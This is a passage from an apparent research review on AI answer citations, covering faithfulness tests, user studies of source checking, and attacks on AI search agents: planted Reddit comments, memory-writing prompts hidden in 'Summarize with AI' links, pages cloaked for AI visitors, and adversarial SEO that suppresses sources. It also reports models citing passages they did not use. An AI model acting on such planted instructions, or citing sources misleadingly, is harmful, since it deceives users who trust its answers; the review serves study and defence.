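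A moved citation shows that a few matching words can determine which passage the model cites, but not where the answer came from. In the Batman case, the model may have read the Ledger passage, taken the answer from it and then attached the wrong number. Or it may have answered from training both times. A citation that doesn't move doesn't prove faithfulness either, because a model could answer from training and then consistently cite the best-matching passage.

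Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage could simply be following instructions, since the planted words really are in that passage and the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passages. They did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits. Their evidence shows that planted words can redirect about one in seven citations on Wikipedia-based questions, which is weaker than their claim that roughly one in seven is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues add that the test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and checking that would require looking inside the model.

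Van Dort and Heuss examine a model's internals using *activation patching*, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which components change the output. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary of the results, shallow heuristics drive the model's citations, in a process that runs in parallel with writing the answer. That would explain how a citation can change while the answer stays the same, though the work covers only one small model.

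Abbas and colleagues designed a test that bears more directly on where the answer came from. They find a value, such as a date, that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again. They conclude that the model relied on the passages if it gives the false value, and that it answered from training if it repeats the original. They set aside answers that contain both values or neither.

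In six open models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could be classified came from training rather than from the passages. Within the Qwen family, the rate generally rose with model size, from 1.2% at half a billion parameters to 13.3% at 14 billion. The four largest models gave citations for 89% to 100% of the claims from training, about the same as for claims from the passages, so a citation did not indicate that the model had used its sources.

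These rates also depend on the design of the test. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. When the false date is wildly implausible, a model may fall back on its training even if it relied on the original passage. The definition by Wallat and colleagues allows for this, since a faithful model may reach the same statement in another way once its source has changed. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model's answer included both dates and a note that the source seemed wrong.

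Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify the claims that came from training with software that checks whether a passage supports a claim, but it did no better than chance. They attribute this to the problem itself, because a model that answers from training will pick a citation that agrees with its answer. The argument is sound for ordinary answers, since a support check can't find a fault when the page does support the claim. But it doesn't fully explain their result, because the software also missed plain contradictions. For the 7-billion-parameter model, none of the 35 cited passages in question still contained the date in the answer, so a person comparing the two dates could have caught every case.

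### Whether support is enough for the reader

To check a single claim, such as the one about grapefruit juice, a reader needs only a page that supports it, as long as the reader judges the page on its own merits. It is riskier to treat the page as a second opinion that happens to agree with the model. Suppose the model recalls a fact incorrectly, and each retrieved page has an independent 10% chance of containing the same mistake. A page picked at random would support the mistake 10% of the time, but a model that can look through five pages for one that agrees will find one 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). These numbers are invented, but in general, agreement is weaker evidence when the model chose the page because it agreed.

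The objection fails when someone wants to know what is causing a system's answers. A hospital pharmacist might find that a chatbot has given the same wrong dose in 30 answers, each citing the same outdated leaflet. The leaflet contains the wrong dose, so it supports all 30 answers. If the leaflet produced them, removing it from the chatbot's document collection should fix the problem. If the model learned the wrong dose in training and cited the leaflet because it matched, the chatbot will keep giving that dose after the leaflet is removed, perhaps with a new citation. The pharmacist can't tell which happened by reading the leaflet. Anyone trying to trace a false answer to a page that an attacker planted would have the same difficulty.

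Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's overviews were no more accurate by physicians' criteria when their cited pages supported more of their statements, and overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. Possible explanations are that the model writes the answer first and then looks for pages that fit, that it relies mostly on its training, or that the pages are out of date. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. The scoring may also hide a link between citation support and accuracy, because 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, which checking an overview's statements against its sources can't detect.

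A display could in principle warn readers about citations that the model did not use, but current detection methods are too weak. The best method that Abbas and colleagues compared measures how much the retrieved passages change the model's probabilities at the exact word being checked. Given one claim from training and one from the passages, it ranks them correctly about 79% of the time. Because claims from training are uncommon, most warnings at that accuracy would still be false. For example, if 80 of 1,000 claims came from training, a detector that caught 70% of those and wrongly flagged 30% of the others would raise 332 warnings, of which only 56 would be right.

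## Whether people open sources and notice bad ones

Software can't yet reliably flag citations that a model did not use, so readers have to check sources themselves. User studies of AI answers measure how often people open sources and notice faults, and how much a link raises trust when nobody opens it.

### Trust in answers with valid and random links

Ding and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2024 with 303 people from an online panel. Each participant typed in ten questions of their own, read ChatGPT's answers (cut to at most three sentences), and rated their trust in each from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations, and gave those who saw citations either valid or random links. The valid links were the top Google results for the text of the answer. The random ones came from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a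 bare numeral, and participants saw the web address only if they hovered over the numeral.

Answers without citations scored 7.73 on average, answers with one citation 8.10, and answers with five 8.17. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. In a regression that adjusts for demographics, a citation added 0.39 points, but 0.27 points were subtracted if it was random. Answers with random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none.

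That last figure is weak evidence that random links raise trust. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and about 87 people saw random links, so the margin of error would be larger than 0.13 even if all their ratings were independent. The gap between valid and random links is also hard to explain, because the numerals looked the same until someone hovered, and participants hovered on only about one answer in ten. Hovering could explain the whole gap only if people who discovered a random link lowered their ratings by almost 3 points, but the answers with random links that people checked still averaged 7.55. Some of the gap probably reflects differences between the two groups of people.

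In a much larger experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine public questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. They randomised whether the text had reference links and whether those links were valid or invalid (broken or hallucinated). Links raised trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, and invalid links raised both as much as valid ones did. The effect was larger among people with less education. It was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions, on inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, and not for vaccines or climate change.

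People asking their own questions show a similar pattern. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a website where users put a question to two anonymous AI search systems and vote for the better response. Across more than 12,000 votes, users favoured responses with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model judge whether each cited page supported its claim. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285, where zero means no association). Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is a correlation. Longer responses, for example, also won more votes and may contain more citations of every kind. Still, a developer who trained a model on such votes could teach it to add irrelevant links.

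Links may also make users think the system did research that it did not do. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) quotes a chatbot user who said of a link in an interview that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". A post-rationalized citation would give the same impression.

But source marks do not always raise trust by much. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 5,151 US adults each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer, either right or wrong. The screenshot included source icons, a statement of the chatbot's confidence, both, or neither. Source icons produced slightly more trust than a confidence percentage, but the indicators often produced no more trust than an answer without them. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Participants could not click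 the icons in a screenshot, so the experiment measured their impressions, not whether they would check the sources.

The participants were poor at spotting errors with or without icons. On average, they rated the accuracy of wrong answers 3.63 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for right answers. One wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose of a blood pressure drug that was five times too high.

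### How often people look

People say they check chatbot answers far more often than they appear to. In a survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, also by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verify answers at least some of the time, though only 14 people said they always do. Reviewing the chatbot's own sources was among the most common methods they named.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI Overview, people clicked one of its cited sources on about 1% of visits. This may be an undercount, because the study covered only the first three cited links and collected them in April, when Google may have been showing different ones. People clicked ordinary search results on 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared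 with 15% for pages without one.

The Pew data can't show that overviews caused the drop, since Google shows them for some kinds of question more than others. Agarwal (2026) tested for causation in a field experiment, using a browser extension to remove AI Overviews for a randomly chosen group of users. According to an account in ProMarket, more than 1,000 people took part for two weeks in early 2026. When an overview appeared, it cut clicks on unpaid search results by 39.8% and raised the number of searches without any click by 34.5%. So a summary with citations partly replaces visits to outside pages. Someone who would have read the FDA's page on grapefruit juice may now read only Google's summary of it. Many of the lost clicks would not have been attempts to check a claim, since people also click to shop or to find a phone number.

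In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chat systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. Hover and click rates stayed below 25% for every system, even though being asked to judge accuracy may have prompted the students to check more. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction scores were mostly above 4 out of 5, and stayed high even for systems with less accurate references. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, the questions were not their own, and the systems date from July 2025.

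The available measurements count different actions, so the rates are not directly comparable:

| Study | What counted as looking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chapekis and colleagues | Clicking one of the first three sources in an AI Overview | About 1% of visits |
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of cited answers (193 of 1,976) |
| Ouyang and Narechania | Clicking a reference in ChatGPT | About 12% |
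| Kim and colleagues (described below) | Clicking at least one source | 26% of answers with sources (318 of 1,232) |

Over ten questions, 83 of the 197 people who saw citations hovered over at least one. The share was 58% among people who saw five citations and 25% among those who saw one, perhaps partly because a mouse is more likely to cross one of five numerals. Hovering is a generous measure of checking, because it can happen by accident and revealed only the address, which can expose an irrelevant link but can't show whether the page supports the claim.

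Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked gave lower trust ratings, which their abstract describes as a decrease in trust "when participants checked". But participants chose for themselves whether to check. Some may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as the theory of trust as "anti-monitoring" predicts. A strange answer could also have caused both the checking and the low rating. The regression adjusts for factors such as age and politics but not for the quality of each answer. To learn whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would have to assign some people at random to check.

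Discovering a bad link did not seem to make people warier. After participants hovered over a random link, their ratings of later answers did not fall significantly.

Li and Aral found that people who trusted the AI answers more also clicked more, but spent less time on the results. People who saw reference links clicked more and spent longer than people who saw the AI answer alone. That second result does not support Peng and Feng's suggestion that citations act as a "stopping cue", though the links also gave people more to click.

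### What people notice when they look

The best evidence that sources help people catch errors comes from Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. One participant accepted the answer at first, then checked the sources, found the mistake and corrected it.

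Participants checked sources in 30 instances, including some where ChatGPT was right and there was no error to catch. When ChatGPT was wrong, participants who checked sources overcame its answer in 7 instances and still submitted it in 4, so checking failed at least 4 times. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that when ChatGPT is wrong, checking fails more often than 4 in 30 (13%).

Kim and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment in which 308 people each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answers included an explanation and whether they included three clickable sources.

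When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised the share of participants who answered correctly from 21.8% to 31.8%. With an explanation, the share rose from 17.2% to 23.1%. The researchers assigned the sources at random, so this is good evidence that sources helped, and it supports the checkability view. But sources also made participants more confident in their own answers, which gave some of them false reassurance. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although more than two thirds of the participants who saw sources still answered incorrectly.

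Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't click. If the two groups were otherwise alike, clicking rescued about 17% of those who would have been wrong:

(37.0 − 24.2) / (100 − 24.2) ≈ 0.17

The people who clicked may have differed from those who didn't, since careful people probably click more. The questions were also unusually hard, because the researchers kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group could answer. Even so, a 17% chance of catching an error is much lower than the 50% assumed earlier for the patient who asks about grapefruit juice.

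The sources in this experiment were real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate, so a wrong answer often conflicted with its own citations. In written comments, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer for that reason. One explained, "I trusted the information in the links more than I trusted Theta's answer". Trusting the sources over the answer works well against a model's mistakes, but it works badly against a planted source because that source agrees with the false answer. A system that selects evidence to persuade, as in some debate experiments, could also remove the conflict these participants relied on.

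Better presentation might lead people to check sources more often. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed liked designs that show an excerpt from the source beside the answer, because an excerpt takes less effort to check than a whole page. One admitted that they would probably not do the extra work in a rush. A reader who sees only the excerpt also depends on whoever chose it.

### Lawyers with a duty to check

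Volunteers in a study lose nothing if they miss a bad source, but a lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its citations and can be fined or suspended. Court records therefore offer some evidence on whether a professional duty makes people check sources.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly fake citations. According to the legal data company Vaquill, it listed 2,184 decisions on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) had put the total at about 712 in December 2025. Vaquill counted 587 US entries involving lawyers and 885 involving people who represented themselves. The lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

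These counts don't show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many fake citations pass unnoticed. The smaller number of lawyer entries doesn't show that the duty to check works, since lawyers and self-represented people may file very different numbers of AI-assisted documents. The database includes warnings as well as penalties, and some entries where AI use is only alleged.

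Even so, the entries show that people with a duty to check their sources do not always do so, even for invented cases. These are the easiest fault to detect, because a search for the case in a legal database finds nothing. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem persists despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Specialist software has not removed it either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

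In court, the opposing side also reads each brief and has a strong reason to look for faults. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over advance payment of legal fees. In January 2026 the defendants complained to the court that the plaintiffs' brief included made-up quotations and legal claims. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool and not checking the citations afterwards. The lawyer filed a new version without quotation marks around the invented passages, but it still described the cases falsely, and the defendants had to write to the court again.

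The plaintiffs' lawyer had a duty to check and missed the faults twice, once before filing and once when correcting the brief. The defendants found them because they could have lost the case over a false account of the law. The faults that survived the correction were also harder to detect, because someone has to read a decision to see that a paraphrase misstates it, while software can search for a quotation.

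Courts can also order payment to people who check sources. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations. A patient who asks a chatbot about a medicine has no opposing side to read the sources and no judge to penalise an error.

### One reader or a thousand

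Even if most people never check, one person who does can protect the rest by reporting the fault to someone who can fix it. The chance of a report depends on how many people see the same content.

Suppose 12% of readers open a source, which is the click rate that Ouyang and Narechania measured for ChatGPT. Suppose also that half of those readers notice the fault, and that a tenth of those who notice it report it. The last two rates are assumptions made for the example. The chance that any one reader reports the fault is then

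0.12 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.006

or 0.6%. If *n* readers act independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − 0.006)ⁿ

This comes to 5.8% with 10 readers and 99.8% with 1,000, so a display that almost never helps any one reader could still expose a fault in something widely read.

The result is sensitive to the rates. The table uses the 1% click rate from the Pew data and the 17% estimate from the experiment with Theta, and still assumes that a tenth of those who notice a fault report it.

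| Open a source | Notice the fault | Report with 10 readers | Report with 100 readers | Report with 1,000 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 50% | 5.8% | 45.2% | 99.8% |
| 12% | 17% | 2.0% | 18.5% | 87.0% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 1% | 17% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 15.6% |

Even at the rates in the top row, the first report would come, on average, from the 167th reader. By then, 166 people would have seen the falsehood, most without noticing it, and the report would protect only later readers.

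The formula also assumes that readers notice faults independently, which is false if they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose that half of all faults are obvious to everyone who opens the source, and the other half are invisible to everyone. On average, people who look still notice a fault half the time. With 10 readers, the chance of a report hardly changes, at 5.7%. With 1,000 readers, it falls from 99.8% to 50%, because nobody can report the invisible faults. A good planted source would belong to the invisible half for most people, since the page exists, looks respectable and supports the answer, so extra readers would help only if some of them knew something that isn't on the page.

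An attacker can also show each false claim to only a few people. A chatbot can write a different answer for each person, and a false answer that only one person sees has a 0.6% chance of being reported. To reach 1,000 people, an attacker could make 100 different false claims and show each to 10 different people. At the rates in the top row, someone would almost certainly report at least one claim, but readers would report only about 6 of the 100 on average. The other 94 would go unchallenged unless those reports led an investigator to them.

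## How attackers plant, substitute and hide sources in AI answers

Some attacks on citations work because the source passes the reader's checks, whether the reader checks that it exists, supports the claim or deserves trust. Others work because the reader can't see that the attacker has shown the AI system a different page from the one the reader gets, or has kept a source out of the answer.

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, keeps *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on citations lists three ways to make an answer look trustworthy: a wrong citation, an invented citation, or a correct citation to data the attacker supplied. *ATLAS* rates this technique "Demonstrated", a lower level than impersonation, which it rates "Realized". The entry does not cover hidden sources or pages that change depending on the visitor.

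### Whether the source exists and supports the claim

Readers can expose an invented citation by searching for it, as with the fake cases in court filings, unless an attacker has created the source. ATLAS has a separate entry for attackers who find a website or software package that a model has made up and then create it, so that the model directs users to something the attacker controls. According to MITRE, different models sometimes make up the same site or package, so an attacker who creates it could reach users of several systems.

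*CiteShade* (2026) examines substituted citations, in which a wrong answer cites a trusted source that does not support it. A reader can expose this kind of attack by opening the source and comparing it with the answer.

### Whether the source deserves trust

A planted source passes both of those checks, because the page is real and contains the claim. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) is the main study of such attacks. The researchers put 176 questions to three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The questions covered 11 topic clusters, such as antivirus software, cryptocurrency and how to cancel a broadband contract. The researchers chose topics where people often rely on community advice and where manipulation could be profitable, so the results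 don't describe web questions in general.

Sites that almost anyone can add to, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that the agents retrieved. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 clusters contained a user-edited page that the agent retrieved for two or more questions. One comment on such a page could therefore reach people who ask different questions, without the attacker having to predict their wording.

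The agents searched Google as usual. When the results included a chosen page, software added about 13 words promoting a made-up product or business to the page's short preview. The researchers posted nothing on the real web. The setup simulates an attacker who controls one sentence on one public page and can't force the search engine to return that page.

| Outcome with one altered page | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
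|---|---|---|---|
| Agent retrieved the altered page (all runs) | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the page (all runs) | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the fake product (all runs) | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report cited the page, if the agent retrieved it | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Report named the fake product, if the agent retrieved the page | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

Out of every 100 runs of STORM, about 76 retrieved the altered page, 55 cited it and 37 named the fake product. A report can cite the page for other information on it without naming the product.

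According to the paper's abstract, agents cited the planted text in 38% to 51% of reports. In the body, that range is the share of reports that *named* the product, counting only runs in which the agent had retrieved the altered page. Over all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named it.

In one run, the user asked for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin. Co-STORM recommended a restaurant that does not exist and linked to the Reddit thread with the planted sentence. Anyone who followed the link would have found the recommendation there. To catch the deception, they would have had to doubt an anonymous comment or look for the restaurant elsewhere. Reddit's moderators have the same difficulty. Zhang explained in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that real people recommend restaurants too, and the text of a comment alone doesn't show whether a recommendation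 is genuine.

A preview has only about 25 words, so 13 extra words make up a large part of it. The researchers therefore also let the agents read whole Reddit threads, up to three of which ended with a longer planted passage. The passage made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved. The agents still named the fake product in their reports in 30% to 53% of the runs that retrieved an altered thread, or 18% to 31% of all runs.

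The results varied widely by topic. When an agent had retrieved the altered page, it named a fake roadside assistance company in 45% to 100% of reports but a fake cryptocurrency in only 0% to 30%. For questions about weight-loss supplements, no agent retrieved the altered page, probably because health authorities' pages dominated the search results.

But some health questions are vulnerable. In a follow-up, the researchers gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from forum posts about supplements with little good evidence behind them. It retrieved the altered page for 21.5% of the questions and named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports.

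None of these rates applies directly to commercial products. Testing those would have meant posting false claims on the real web, which Zhang and colleagues considered unethical, so they counted the products' citations instead. User-edited pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 from OpenAI's deep research tool. OpenAI's tool may therefore be far less exposed to this attack, though a system can also read pages it doesn't cite.

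### Planted posts in commercial AI search

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested commercial services with made-up content designed to be harmless. In April 2026, using only ordinary accounts on public platforms, they published 27 articles on three topics: an invented concept, an invented product and an opinion on a subject that people already discussed. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers that the researchers could recognise in later answers. They then questioned ten AI search services, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's, every day for a week.

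Eight of the ten services cited the articles about the invented concept within seven days. Across all three topics that week, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited one of the articles, and 7.5% repeated the distinctive material.

An invented concept, such as the fake disease "bixonimania", is an easy target because nothing else on the web contradicts the attacker. Counting only the days after a service first cited a planted article, 62.9% of answers about the invented concept cited the planted articles, compared with 18.8% of answers on the opinion topic. Only 3.5% of the opinion answers repeated the planted material. Liu and colleagues caution that the topics differed in several ways, so the amount of existing discussion may not explain the whole gap.

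The warning sign for a reader who opened one of these articles would have been the lack of independent coverage of the invented concept. Writing style would have helped less, because *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote about one in five of the sources that generative search engines cite.

The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days, but some services still cited them up to four days later. A reader who followed one of those links could no longer see the article.

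Attackers can also pay someone to plant sources for them. Liu and colleagues paid one marketing firm $14 to promote an invented research technique, and the firm delivered 13 public posts in under half an hour. Within another hour, Doubao, a Chinese AI service, had cited one of the posts and repeated the invented terms. This shows that an attacker needs little money or skill, though a single purchase can't show how often such services succeed.

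Companies already try this on real communities. The moderators of a Reddit forum for "biohackers", people who experiment on themselves with supplements and drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, the moderators blamed sellers who were flooding the forum to influence chatbots' answers.

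An attacker can also change which sources an assistant prefers without altering any web content. Many assistants save facts about a user and apply them in later conversations. Security researchers at Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to write to this memory. The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and similar links. A user who clicked one got a summary, but the prompt also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or an authority. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law.

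This is good evidence that companies attempt such manipulation, but not that it works. Microsoft gives no success rate. It reports that results varied by assistant and that some earlier attacks no longer work on its own Copilot. If an attempt succeeded, the user might see an accurate link to a real company's page weeks later, with no sign of why the assistant chose it. A user who thought to check the assistant's saved memories would find the instruction there.

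### Why blocking worked and filters failed

Zhang and colleagues also tried defences against planted text. The simplest was to stop Co-STORM from retrieving from eight user-edited platforms. This necessarily keeps out any comment planted on those platforms, but it also removes honest advice, such as tips from people who have managed to cancel the broadband contract in question. Co-STORM did not search for replacement sources. It used 10.2 sources per question, down from 12.5, and made about two fewer citations per report.

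Measured quality fell only slightly. The reports' average score dropped from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and a measure of source diversity dropped from 0.604 to 0.585. Zhang and colleagues argue that these measures miss much of what community advice adds, because the scores mainly reflect how well the model writes. That is plausible, but the study has little direct evidence that the reports became less useful to readers. A fixed list of platforms also misses other publicly editable sites and ordinary sites that an attacker has broken into.

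One common type of filter for planted text discards passages that a language model rates as improbable. This works against the garbled text that some automated attacks produce. The planted text in this study was slightly more fluent than genuine posts, so the filter would have discarded the genuine posts first. Three measures of this kind, tested on 300 altered and 300 genuine snippets, scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

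The researchers also looked for signs of the attack in finished reports by comparing each successfully attacked report with the clean report on the same question. The pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, while clean reports on different questions from the same cluster averaged only 0.72 to 0.80. An extra recommendation changes very little of a long report, so a filter that looks for unusual reports has almost nothing to detect. In real use, the filter would also have no clean report for comparison.

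Zhang and colleagues estimated that using a language model to screen retrieved passages for manipulation would require 7% to 11% more model calls if it screened only user-edited pages, and 33% to 61% more if it screened everything. They did not test how well this screening would work. Their results are therefore evidence against lightweight statistical filters, but do not show whether a capable model could do better.

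### Whether the reader and the AI system saw the same page

AI systems often identify themselves when they request a page, so a website can send them different text from what it shows people. People who follow a link usually assume that they are seeing the page the AI system read. SPLX, an AI security company, demonstrated this attack in October 2025 on a website it controlled. The site sent AI systems a false and damaging profile of a person and showed ordinary visitors a different one. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, repeated the false profile, as did other AI tools. The demonstration doesn't show how often such an attack would succeed.

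A reader who clicked through would find that the page did not support the answer. They would be right to distrust the claim, but would probably blame the AI system, since unsupported citations are common even when there is no attacker.

Missing text is harder to notice. Suppose a supplement seller's site warns shoppers about a dangerous drug interaction but omits the warning from the copy it serves to AI systems. Every statement in the AI's answer could match the page a reader opens, and only someone who read the whole page would learn about the omission.

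To find out how common such differences are, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested each page both as an ordinary browser and as various AI agents, at nearly the same time. Because pages also change between visits, for instance when headlines rotate, they repeated the browser visits and counted only differences larger than the changes between those visits. The method found 97% of the differences they had planted in test pages.

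In October 2026, about 5% of 4,705 popular sites served an altered page to a visitor using ChatGPT's name. Most of these differences probably had nothing to do with AI, since 2.9% of sites did the same for a visitor posing as an unknown research bot. Only four sites sent AI agents text that was meant for AI systems and not sent to browsers. On three of them, the text was part of technical documentation. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI agents a bank's sponsored copy that it left out of the page for human readers.

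Deliberate deception of this kind therefore seems rare on popular sites, at least in the week of the study. But Chen and colleagues could not send requests from OpenAI's network, so they would have missed a site that altered its pages only for the real ChatGPT. A comparison made today also can't show what a site sent an AI system last month. Proving that requires a stored copy of the page the system received.

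### Whether a source is missing

Every check described so far starts from a link. If an attacker has kept a source out of the answer, the reader has no link to open and no reason to suspect that a source is missing.

Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, showed that text on one page can push another page out of an answer. They tested this with their research group's main website and its GitHub page. In an ordinary search for the group, the website ranked first and the GitHub page was among the top five results. After the researchers added text to the GitHub page that discredited other sources about their work, Bing Copilot and Perplexity often failed to cite the main website, though the paper does not give a rate.

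In this case an ordinary search would have exposed the omission, but people use AI answers partly to avoid searching. The result is also dated, because Microsoft added protections to its system after Nestaas and colleagues reported the problem in March 2024.

The same study found that rival sellers have a reason to attack one another. Each seller gained recommendations by attacking, whatever the others did, but when several attacked at once, the AI search engines recommended all of them less than if none had attacked. Competition could therefore remove useful sources from answers even if no seller wanted that.

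Sources also go missing when websites block AI systems. Chen and colleagues found that about 21% of popular sites refused a visitor that identified itself as ChatGPT but accepted the same visitor when it identified itself as a browser. This figure overstates the problem for real products, because many sites were rejecting a visitor that could not prove its identity. Anthropic's real page-fetching tool retrieved 77% of the pages that sites had refused to the researchers' imitation of it.

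Blocking AI agents may also favour bad sources. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt that lists pages automated visitors should avoid. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites with such a file barred at least one AI agent from the whole site, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. Many of these rules target software that collects training data, so the sites that use them may still appear in AI answers. Even so, the gap suggests that an attacker who spreads false news may face less competition, because some of the outlets that would contradict it have opted out.

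Finally, the AI system may retrieve a source but not show it, as with the uncited FDA page described earlier. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, OmniThink cited 428 of the 1,043 pages it retrieved (41%), while STORM cited 99%. Leaving out irrelevant pages is normal and often helpful, so an uncited page alone is not a sign of suppression.

The attacks call for different checks, and opening the link is enough for only some of them:

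| Attack | What the attacker controls | What a reader finds on opening the link | What exposes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Text that the AI system reads | No such source, unless the attacker has created it | A search for the source |
| Substituted citation | Text that the AI system reads | A trusted source that does not support the claim | Comparing the source with the answer |
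| Planted source | A comment, post or page on the public web | A real page that supports the claim | Judging who wrote the page and whether independent sources agree |
| Manipulated memory | A button or link that the user clicks | A real page from a source the assistant now favours | The assistant's list of saved memories |
| Page that differs for AI visitors | A website | A different page from the one the AI system read | A stored copy of what the system received |
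| Suppressed source | A competing page, or the AI system itself | Nothing, because the answer has no link to it | An independent search, or a record of everything the system retrieved |

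## Whether signed media credentials withstand forgery and removal

An attacker can plant a source just by commenting on a public page, but forging a media credential requires getting past a digital signature. How hard that is depends on the devices that sign files and the validators that check them.

### How a photograph gets its credential

The photojournalist's picture of a flood goes through these steps:

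1. The camera writes *assertions*, which are labelled statements about when, where and how the picture came to exist. C2PA requires at least one assertion about actions, such as creating the file or editing it.
2. The camera computes a *hash* of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one of the bits that went into it.
3. The camera combines the hashes of the picture and the assertions into a single record and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone can check the resulting *signature* with the matching public key, but producing it takes the private one.
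4. The camera adds a *certificate*, in which an outside authority vouches that the public key belongs to this product. The assertions, hashes, signature and certificate together make up the manifest.
5. When the photographer crops the picture, the editing software records the change in a new manifest, signs that, and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the history.
6. A validator recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and confirms that the certificate traces back to a *trust list* of accepted authorities.
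7. The website or app turns the result into an icon.

### What a valid signature proves

A file passes if three things hold:

- Hash(protected part of the file) = the hash in the signed record
- Verify(public key, signed record, signature) = true
- an authority on the trust list issued the certificate for that public key

Unless someone has broken the cryptography, a valid signature shows that nobody has changed the manifest or the protected part of the file since signing, and that the signer was able to use a certified key. The signer could still have stolen the key or tricked a camera into signing the wrong thing.

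The assertions in a signed credential can be false. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes C2PA as a declarative system, in which a valid signature ties a statement to a key whether or not the statement is true. The file's recorded history can also have gaps. C2PA (2025) accepts that someone may modify a file without updating its record, and that a later signer may attach a new credential. People can then trust the file because they trust that signer. For example, when a newsroom removes a photographer's credential to protect a source and signs the picture again, readers are relying on the newsroom alone.

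### The camera that signed a flying pug

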